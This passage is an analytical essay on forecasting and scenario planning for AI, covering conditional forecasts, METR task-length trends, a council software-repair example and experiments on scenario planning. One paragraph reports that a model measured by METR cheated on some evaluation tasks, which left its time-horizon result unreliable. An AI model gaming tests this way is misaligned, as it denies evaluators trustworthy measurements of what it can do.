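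The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" differs from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that most of the panel would. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to an update to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

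Scoblic and Tetlock propose attaching probabilities to short-term questions rather than to the scenarios themselves. For each scenario, planners write a cluster of questions whose answers would show whether the world is moving towards it. Every question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will the US labour force participation rate average less than 61% in 2028?" passes this test, but "Will AI disrupt the labour market?" does not.

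Their example used the RAND Corporation's four scenarios for China in 2050. For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023 (it grew by about 5%), and when its international television network would overtake Voice of America in weekly viewers in Africa. One answer is weak evidence, but if the forecasts for a varied set of questions all move in the same direction, planners have a reason to change their plans. *Future Indices*, from the Washington think tank CSET, describes a similar project, Foretell, which broke large scenarios about technology and security into near-term questions for a crowd of forecasters.

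The same can be done for Take-Off, the British government scenario in which AI overtakes experts while remaining insecure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected Americans to report $50 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2028 if AI progress is rapid, and $35 billion if it is slow. Reported losses in 2025 were nearly $21 billion. If $50 billion is the middle estimate under rapid progress, the chance of exceeding it is about 50%. The other percentages in this table are invented.

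| Question | Chance of yes if the world is heading for Take-Off | Chance of yes if not | A yes multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do reported cybercrime losses exceed $50 billion in 2028? | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Does US labour force participation average below 61% in 2028? | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Does AI cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2028? | 15% | 5% | 3 |

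Suppose a department starts by giving Take-Off 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If all three answers are yes, the odds become

1/9 × 2.5 × 4 × 3 = 30/9

or about 77%. If all three are no, the chance falls to about 4%.

If the questions overlap, this overstates what the department would learn. The institute's forecasters thought cyberattacks were among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster, so a single attack could make the answers to the first and third questions both yes. If the third question then added nothing, the chance would be about 53%. The department would learn more from questions whose answers depend on different causes.

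Scoblic and Tetlock's main selling point is that planners needn't wait for the answers, because the forecasts themselves give an early warning. In this example, 10% for Take-Off implies a forecast of

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%

for the cybercrime question. If good forecasters later put it at 29%, and the figures in the table still hold, the implied chance of Take-Off is 30%. So a change of six percentage points, which could come from a few forecasters having a bad week, would triple the probability of the scenario. The warning is early but faint, which is another reason to look at several questions at once.

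Hiring a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to forecast a cluster of questions used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. AI has mostly removed the cost and delay. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. A department could afford hundreds of questions for each scenario and update the forecasts every day.

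But the two middle columns of the table are conditional forecasts. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

Even a good conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose a minister asks how high cybercrime losses will be if the government restricts new AI models. Forecasters may correctly predict higher losses with restrictions than without them, even if restrictions don't cause crime, because governments are more likely to impose them when crime is already rising. To estimate the policy's effect, forecasters have to hold other circumstances fixed, which requires asking many more questions.

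### How good are five-year odds?

Many scenario planners reply that putting probabilities on scenarios is false precision. If nobody knows how AI will affect work in 2031, they argue, writing "12%" only makes ignorance look like knowledge. *A Better Crystal Ball* itself concedes that three to five years out, even the best forecasters become increasingly hard to distinguish from people guessing at random. *Limits of Prediction*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, accepts that analysts do well when they extend present trends. But it compares even the most experienced analysts to people throwing darts when they predict over a longer period or predict a break with the past, which is mostly what scenarios are about.

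Few researchers have tested this, because they would have to wait years for the outcomes. Tetlock asked forecasters in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and he, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts after 2022 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasters judged whether each of about twenty countries and groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and whether 40 borders or breakaway regions would change. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had about a minute per country.

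On nuclear weapons, the specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters. When they gave a country a probability above 50%, they were right 51 times out of 66, against 46 out of 83 for the others. They also beat a formula that always predicted the average rate of change, even though the formula used the true rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, both groups beat the formula, but the specialists did no better than the other forecasters. Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

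This evidence is enough to reject the claim that forecasts beyond five years are always worthless, but not to trust a particular one. Tetlock and colleagues themselves describe their questions as easy ones in a calm period of history. Borders rarely move, and in 1997 most of the countries that might build a nuclear bomb were known to be trying. These subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than AI.

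Forecasts about AI have a poor record. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions whose answers were known by September 2025. For three tests of language models and one mathematics contest, it lists the probability that participants had given to the actual result.

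| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these were four unrelated questions, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of

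0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000, that all four would turn out as they did. They were obviously related, since whatever makes a model better at mathematics often makes it better at exams. Some experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted therefore count the whole period from 2022 to 2026 as one large miss, after which forecasts may do better. That helps a lot, but even if all four results had a single cause, the superforecasters gave the combination at most 2.3%.

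Other experts think that the usual forecasting method, which starts from how often something has happened before and adjusts a little, does not work for AI. They expect its forecasts to keep missing, as they have so far. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward. The most sceptical quarter gave 30%. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of these problems that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among the recent underestimates.

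If AI solves one by 2040, the median expert's 60% forecast will have a respectable Brier score of 0.32, whether the solution comes in 2026 or 2039. For a five-year plan, an error about the date can matter more than an error about the eventual outcome.

Forecasts over one year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the figures were 60% and 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These results support building clusters out of short-term questions, but a good forecast of next year's test scores doesn't show who is right about the next decade. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated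 to their views about the long-term risks.

A planner also cannot simply raise every forecast about technology, because the people who underestimated AI in that tournament overestimated clean energy. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming the current trend continues, did at least as well as individual forecasters across all the questions.

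Repeated revisions in the same direction can be a sign of a flawed forecasting method, because someone who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel again about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Superforecasters had moved from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. One increase could be a reasonable response to news, but several years of increases would suggest that the method is missing something.

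The critics are right that a probability of 12% for 2031 deserves little trust, especially if it concerns AI. But we know that forecasters underestimated AI, and by how much, only because they gave numbers. If they had written in 2022 that a gold medal was "conceivable", they could now claim to have foreseen it.

### Which side of the line?

Someone who has to act often needs much less than a precise probability. Suppose a hospital group can pay £2 million to keep a backup system that works without its network. If AI makes cyberattacks much worse by 2031, the backup will save £20 million, and otherwise nothing. On expected cost alone, the backup is worth buying if

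*p* × £20 million > £2 million

that is, if the chance *p* is above 10%. In general the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. The benefits agency's 25% came from the same kind of comparison, and here too experts need to settle a disagreement only if their estimates fall on different sides of the line.

The group can also use the threshold to see how wrong a forecast would have to be to change the decision. A forecast of 1% would have to be too low by a factor of ten, but at 7% a small error is enough. When a decision depends on AI progress, 7% and 10% are too close to tell apart, since superforecasters in 2022 gave a probability of 7.2% to the actual result on one of the language tests.

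A threshold works best in the middle of the scale. A catastrophe does so much harm that even a tiny chance of one can justify an expensive precaution, but people are bad at estimating tiny chances. The institute's median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A government with a threshold of 0.5% would have to know which kind of progress to expect before it could decide whether to act. Tetlock's long-range study couldn't have helped, because its scale had nothing between 0 and 10%, and 65% of the answers were zero.

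The Istanbul experiment gives a more direct reason for caution. Suppose a foreign ministry in 1982 would have prepared for a diplomatic rupture if the chance was above 0.3%. The forecasters who read only about the rupture gave 0.14% on average, so the ministry would have done nothing if it had asked them. Those who also read about Poland gave an average above 0.3%, so the ministry would have prepared if it had asked them instead, even though the event described to them was less likely.

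## How far products already on sale can support a five-year projection

Forecasters have underestimated AI since 2022, so a planner may not want to base a plan for 2031 on their probabilities. The planner could instead start from components, meaning products or capabilities already on sale and in use, and work out what people could build from them in five years. Companies already sell software agents that repair computer programs, for example, so the planner doesn't have to guess whether agents can do this, but still has to guess how much better they will get, how well they will work as part of a larger service and how long organisations will take to adopt them.

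### The method

1. List the components that the service needs, with the price, reliability and number of users of each.
2. Put laboratory demonstrations on a second list, and inventions that nobody has made yet on a third.
3. Project the price and reliability of each component to the date when the organisation has to choose it.
4. Combine the components and estimate how often the whole service would work.
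5. Add the time that purchasing, legal approval, construction and training take.
6. Write the story, and label each claim in it so that readers can see where it came from.

An agent's price is best measured per finished job. One that costs £20 per attempt and succeeds 46% of the time costs about £43 per finished job, before anyone checks the work. The price also depends on how hard the job is. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human volunteers had needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% improvement. The AI models were cheaper only for budgets below a limit that ranged from $0 for the weakest model to $3,300 for the best.

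### A repair service for a town council

Suppose a town council wants faults in its software mended overnight by 2031. Residents use its programs to pay fines, book waste collections and apply for school places, and something breaks about 1,000 times a year. A typical repair takes a programmer three hours at £60 an hour, or £180. (The council and all amounts in pounds are invented.)

The service needs a chat assistant to take the fault report, a coding agent to repair the program and a monitoring agent to check whether the program keeps working. The best reliability figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how agents perform on its researchers' real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the results for autumn 2026, and the UK Government Office for Science gives the number of ChatGPT users.

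| Component | Price | Reliability | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Free, or a monthly subscription | 69% of communication tasks | About 800 million a week for ChatGPT in late 2025 |
| Coding agent | $2,400 a day for the median OpenAI researcher | 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours | OpenAI's researchers, among many others |
| Monitoring agent | Included above | 79% when watching AI training runs | The same researchers |

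These figures apply only roughly to the council. School admission forms are simpler than AI research, but the programs behind them may be 20 years old and badly documented. OpenAI's researchers may also have better models than the company sells. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work, since the same agents reached only 25% when writing software for running finished models.

The council's second list would include the models that Anthropic has built but not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the best of these models rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The council can't buy that model, so it can't base its plans on it. An agent that learns each program's quirks as it works and retains them permanently would go on the third list.

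The next step is to project the success rate. It doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and it can double once more, to 92%, but not twice. Any sensible curve has to flatten, and the data don't show where. The council could therefore try several values. If an attempt costs £20, a programmer spends half an hour (£30) checking each repair, and failed repairs go back to the programmers, the average cost with a success rate *s* is

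£20 + £30 + (1 − *s*) × £180

The expected cost is £147 at today's 46% success rate, £104 at 70% and £68 at 90%, compared with £180 without the agent. The service breaks even at a success rate of about 28%. It would have lost money in March 2026 and saved money by October, so the plan doesn't depend on better models, provided the agents do as well on the council's programs as on OpenAI's.

TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes. If the council wants a programmer to approve each repair, residents won't get repairs overnight and will have to wait until the programmer arrives at work.

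### The time that adoption takes

Suppose the council needs 9 months to choose a supplier and sign a contract, 12 months to connect the agent to its old programs, and 12 months to run it alongside the programmers before relying on it. The council then has to start in April 2028, 33 months ahead, to open the service in January 2031. The agent in the 2031 scenario is therefore a product of 2028, unless the contract lets the supplier replace the model later, in which case somebody has to test each new version.

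Better AI would shorten some of this. Connecting programs is a programming job, so agents might cut it from 12 months to 4, but they can't shorten the wait between meetings of the council's purchasing committee.

The Government Office for Science expects barriers to adoption in all of its futures. In Slow Burn, they include legal liability, public opposition and organisations that are slow to adapt. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI outgrows the electricity grid and data centres, so organisations have to choose where to use it. Only the council's supplier needs to build anything, but a shortage could still raise the price the council pays per attempt. At a success rate of 70%, the council could pay up to £96 per attempt before the service lost money.

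Individuals adopt AI products much faster than councils do. The number of people using ChatGPT each week roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Residents may well expect an assistant like this years before their council can offer one.

The story for 2031 could now go like this. One evening, a resident finds that the school admission form rejects her postcode, and she tells the council's chat assistant. An agent finds the cause and writes a fix overnight. A programmer approves it at nine, and the form works by ten. The agent correctly fixes seven in ten such faults, and the council employs one fewer programmer than in 2026.

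| Claim in the story | Label |
|---|---|
| An assistant takes the report and an agent writes the repair | Component, on sale in 2026 |
| The agent gets seven in ten faults right | Projection from 46% in October 2026 |
| A programmer approves every repair | Assumption about the council's rules |
| The service is running by 2031 | Assumption of a 33-month delay |
| The council employs one programmer fewer | Calculated from the other claims |

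With the labels, a reader who doubts one claim can change it and see how the others change. If the success rate stays at 46%, programmers spend about 2,100 hours a year on repairs and checks instead of 1,400, and the council probably needs all of them.

### Twenty steps in a row

OpenAI's 46% is for whole tasks. Often a planner has figures only for the parts of a service and has to combine them. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps, from reproducing the fault to updating the instructions. If failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that every step succeeds is

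0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 at 95% reliability per step

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 at 99%

A repair service that depends on 20 steps, each of which works 95% of the time, would fail on almost two repairs in three. For the service to complete 95% of repairs, each step would have to work about 99.7% of the time.

Correcting errors helps enormously. Suppose an automatic test after each step catches four out of five failures, and the agent then tries that step once more. The reliability of a step rises to

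0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and 0.988²⁰ is about 0.79. The council would more than double the share of successful repairs without a better model.

That calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is often false. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for an agent built on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again would help.

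Failures that cluster in this way also make the 36% too pessimistic. In the extreme case, the same 5% of repairs go wrong at every step, so the whole service works 95% of the time. The true figure could be anywhere between 36% and 95%, and the council can't find it by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. It should time and score complete repairs as soon as it has some.

High reliability is also hard to measure. METR publishes the length of tasks that models complete 50% and 80% of the time. It doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that 50% is a low standard. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes. In real use, a bad repair to a payment form could charge thousands of residents twice.

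### Sixty more months

METR's measure of task length is the most widely used trend in AI, and it is tempting to extend it to 2031. The Government Office for Science's figures, 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, amount to a factor of 180 in 23 months, or a doubling about every 3.1 months. After 60 more months at that rate, the length would be

12 hours × 2^(60 ÷ 3.07) ≈ 9.2 million hours

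or about 4,600 person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year. A team of 100 people would need 46 years.

The same government report says elsewhere that task length doubles about every seven months, the rate that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found for 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, the projected task length for February 2031 is 2.3 person-years, 2,000 times shorter than the previous projection.

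The choice of starting date matters almost as much. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 could already do 4-minute tasks when it came out in March 2023. The record for task length therefore barely moved for a year, and a trend that begins in March 2024 leaves that year out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives another rate, a doubling every four months.

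| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Task length in February 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's data for 2019 to early 2025 | 2.3 person-years |
| 4.7 months | 4 minutes in March 2023, 12 hours in February 2026 | 44 person-years |
| 4 months | Newsroom America | 197 person-years |
| 3.1 months | 4 minutes in March 2024, 12 hours in February 2026 | 4,600 person-years |

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for the model, Claude Opus 4.6, runs from 5 to 66 hours. Extrapolating from 4 minutes in March 2024 through the low end of that interval gives about 200 person-years for 2031, while using the high end gives about 2 million.

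METR could do little to narrow this with its old tasks. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. In June 2026 it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

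*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. This is reassuring about the past trend, but over 60 months, a doubling time 10% longer than 3.1 months would reduce the projected task length by about 70%.

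Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise in time horizons since March 2024 came from this easier range. But that explains little of the recent speed, because by Lee's figures models had already reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and the rise from there to 12 hours still implies a doubling about every 3.4 months.

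In the Government Office for Science's scenarios where AI progress continues, AI completes tasks of "a month or longer" by 2030. The faster trend would reach tasks of a working month in early 2027, and the slower one in the spring of 2028. "Or longer" could include much longer tasks, but the office was right not to extend the trend to tasks of thousands of person-years in a government planning document.

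### Tests and ordinary work

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but that models are weaker where the work needs judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. This is harder for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to confirm.

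METR also lists reasons why its task lengths don't carry over to ordinary jobs. The tasks are self-contained and a computer scores the results. The people timed on the tasks were skilled but knew nothing about the particular project, so an 8-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates in the style of METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam accepts that an expert in the field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but even a tenfold difference would leave the METR-style estimates three or four times longer than his.

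A factor of 41 is a little over five doublings, so if the gap stayed the same, it would only mean a delay of one and a half to three years at the rates above. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of real tasks that AI handles at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period to judge by, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. Still, the figures from real work are clearly the better starting point for the council. Someone who took the 12 hours from METR's chart would expect the agent to complete a three-hour repair easily, but at OpenAI it fails at such tasks more than half the time.

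### What a list of products misses

People can improve a service a lot without improving the model inside it. The Government Office for Science expects that even if AI progress slows sharply, companies will keep finding new ways to build AI into products. Marcus, who is generally sceptical of AI companies' claims, thinks much of the recent progress in coding came from tools around the model, such as programs that run the code and check the result. The tests that raised the success rate of the council's 20-step repair from 36% to 79% are one such improvement. A planner can count on some of these gains because they depend more on effort than on new discoveries.

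Critics of the method reply that five years is long enough for inventions that aren't on any list of products. Some already exist but aren't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. If that pace lasted, five years would bring more than nine years of progress at the old rate, and the council's list would go out of date about twice as fast. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

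The British scenarios of 2023 allow a rough test of both arguments. Someone who had made a list of components that year would have put GPT-4 at the top, with its 4-minute tasks. Treating GPT-4 as fixed would have given 4 minutes for February 2026 as well. A doubling every seven months would have given

4 minutes × 2^(35 ÷ 7) = 128 minutes

and the actual figure was 12 hours. Extending the trend was far better than assuming no progress, but still too low by a factor of almost six. (METR published the seven-month rate only in 2025, so a planner in 2023 would have had to work it out alone.)

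The scenarios themselves did not depend on a list of products. In the 2026 revision, the Government Office for Science left their five broad uncertainties almost unchanged but had to rewrite all of the supporting evidence.

A forecaster who listed the products on sale in 2023 could have anticipated some of the changes between that year and 2026. Chatbots became agents partly because developers connected them to tools that were already on sale, and ChatGPT's growth to hundreds of millions of users required no new invention. The forecaster could not have foreseen other changes from that list. Models that reason at length before answering came from a new training method, although Kokotajlo had expected something similar in his 2021 story. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model at a fraction of the usual cost, and the US government turned from safety towards growth.

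A projection from components is therefore more useful as the cautious end of a range than as a best guess, at least for what AI can do. The same projection can easily be too optimistic about what organisations do with AI. For example, a capable agent might be available to the council in 2028, but the contract might still not be agreed in 2031.

### Sixteen million combinations

In IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), Stefan Michel, a professor at the Swiss business school, rejects combining technologies into a story. He listed 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to wearable devices, and asked ChatGPT how many interactions they have. The answer was 16,777,239. Nobody can follow that many, so he thinks companies should give up on scenarios, which he believes work best with a single uncertainty, such as the price of oil.

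The number is slightly wrong. The 24 technologies form

2²⁴ − 24 − 1 = 16,777,191

sets of two or more. The small error doesn't affect the argument, but the way of counting does. Every new entry on the list doubles the total, so splitting "cloud computing" into storage and processing would add another 16 million combinations without changing anything in the world. Michel's list also has separate entries for deep learning and for advanced machine learning, although the first is a kind of the second. There are only 276 pairs, and most of them, such as blockchain and wearable devices, make no difference to most decisions.

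The council's choice depends mainly on machine learning, language processing, cloud computing and cybersecurity. These four technologies form 11 combinations of two or more. A small team could discuss them all in an afternoon, but it doesn't need to, because it can start from the decision and ask what would reverse it. A success rate below 28% would reverse it, as would a much higher price or a law requiring that a person write all public software.

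Michel's argument is stronger if he means that nobody can tell in advance which combinations to ignore. Somebody at the council will cross out quantum computing, which may later break the encryption that protects the payment forms. Discarding combinations always carries this risk. A planner can reduce but not remove it by asking outsiders what is missing.

Michel recommends that companies learn by using AI and adjust as they go, instead of using scenarios. That is good advice where mistakes do little harm, but it is less help to a company deciding whether to build a power station, which can't be tried on a small scale first. The council can use scenarios and also learn by using AI. An agent could attempt the next 100 faults for £5,000, at £50 each including the check. The measured success rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points, which is enough to tell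 a rate of 46% from one of 28%.

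## Whether using scenarios leads to better decisions

Scenario planning is hard to test, and few people have tried. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios and says that researchers have tested few of them.

It is also unclear whether a test should measure changed opinions, changed choices, more robust choices or better results. Suppose the managers of the benefits agency spend a day with the British AI scenarios. They may come away more worried about insecure AI, which changes their opinion. Their choice changes if they then leave to officials final decisions that they would otherwise have automated. That choice is more robust if it works acceptably in more of the scenarios. The result is better if, by 2031, the agency has spent less or wronged fewer people than it otherwise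 would have. A robust choice can still lead to a worse result, just as fire insurance loses money for most people who buy it.

There is decent evidence that scenarios change people's opinions, some evidence that they change people's choices and make those choices more robust, and almost no evidence that they lead to better results.

### Seventy-nine ways to run a fishery

The best evidence on robust choices comes from *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017). Participants were asked to recommend a strategy for a fishery that would balance income against the environment under great uncertainty. They explored the options on a computer dashboard, which showed some of them scenarios and others forecasts.

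Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, described the set-up in a talk covered in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023). Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, the researchers had identified 18 with a relatively high expected value, meaning a good average result when each future is weighted by its probability. Five of the 18 were also robust, so someone who picked one of the 18 at random would choose a robust strategy 28% of the time.

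People given scenarios and people given forecasts explored the options in much the same way and were equally good at finding strategies with a high expected value. But those with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Those with forecasts were more likely to say that they had pictured a single future and planned for it. Only the forecast group had seen probabilities, which didn't seem to help them.

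Because the researchers assigned people to the two displays at random, the displays probably caused the difference. But the task favored scenarios, because the robust strategies were among those with a high expected value, so people gave up little by focusing on the worst case. Where robustness means giving up a lot of expected value, as it did for the benefits agency when insecure AI was unlikely, the same focus could lead people to give up too much for safety.

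### Experts, railways and poker chips

For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that wanted advice on what to build over the next 30 years. The participants dealt with such decisions at work and included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners.

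A few days before the discussions, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. In the morning, the groups discussed their scenarios and voted with poker chips. Each person divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful. Everyone then answered the original questions again. After lunch, they saw all the scenarios, compared votes and answered a third time.

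At a state transport department, 55.1% of 343 judgments had changed by the end of the day. At an ocean port, 69.5% of 285 judgments had changed, while average confidence stayed at 0.81 on a scale where 1 means certain.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because there was no control group. People often answer the same question differently a few days later, even if nothing has happened in between. The port's questionnaire also had seven levels of confidence, compared with four in the transport department's, so it picked up smaller changes of mind. That alone could explain why more judgments changed at the port.

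The direction of the changes is more informative, because it tended to match what the expert's group had found in its scenario. After the morning session at the port, experts changed 62 judgments about investments that their group had found useful, and 63% of these became more favourable. The share was 31% for investments that the group had found wasteful and 48% for the rest, which is about what random changes would produce.

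The experts seem to have judged an investment partly by how it would do in the future they had just spent a morning discussing. Scenarios were assigned at random, so this can't be because fans of railways picked a scenario that was good for railways. The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because the experts who answered the questionnaire had also cast the votes that decided which investments counted as useful. Still, people who are shown a single story about AI will probably lean towards whatever would work in that story.

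The experts who had been certain beforehand changed their judgments less often. At the port, they changed 37% of their judgments, compared with 71% for the whole group. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since someone who is already certain can't become more confident.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, came closest to measuring choices. There, 27 experts chose among four ways to invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and decide later. The share choosing the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share choosing the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%.

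Phadnis and colleagues report that a shift this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But their test treats the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people. An expert who became more cautious during the day probably changed several answers. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible, so some experts may have given the answers they thought the organizers wanted. Nor is the more flexible option always better. Engineers had given much of America's infrastructure poor grades, and a region that badly needs a new bridge may lose more by waiting than by building the wrong one.

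### More confident or less?

Many supporters of scenarios hope they cure overconfidence. Two early experiments had opposite results. In Schoemaker (1993), business students estimated quantities such as a company's market share and gave a range around each estimate that they were 90% sure contained the true value. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology students for forecasts five decades ahead, on subjects such as the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none.

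Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker did not, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were too confident, and neither result shows whether the participants were.

The wording of the exercise may matter more than the stories. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, gave 264 people diagrams of what drives British house prices and asked for a high and a low value a year ahead. Each person had to give either "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values. The gap between high and low averaged about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". Estimates of coronavirus deaths also varied most with "surprising", and the other two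 words did not differ significantly.

This finding challenges scenario planners, who usually ask for plausible extremes and believe that doing so broadens people's thinking more than asking for probabilities would. The UK Government Office for Science asked for plausible extremes when it chose its outcomes for 2030, and its experts might have described stranger futures if it had asked for surprising ones. But the experiment's participants were members of the public recruited online, and it measured the width of their estimates, which can be too wide as well as too narrow.

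### Asking people whether it helped

Several studies measure the quality of decisions by asking the people who made them. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

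Meissner and Wulf also found less framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. For example, a manager may reject a plan that "loses 400 of 600 jobs" but accept one that "saves 200 of 600". This is better evidence than the ratings because a researcher can observe the inconsistency without asking anyone's opinion.

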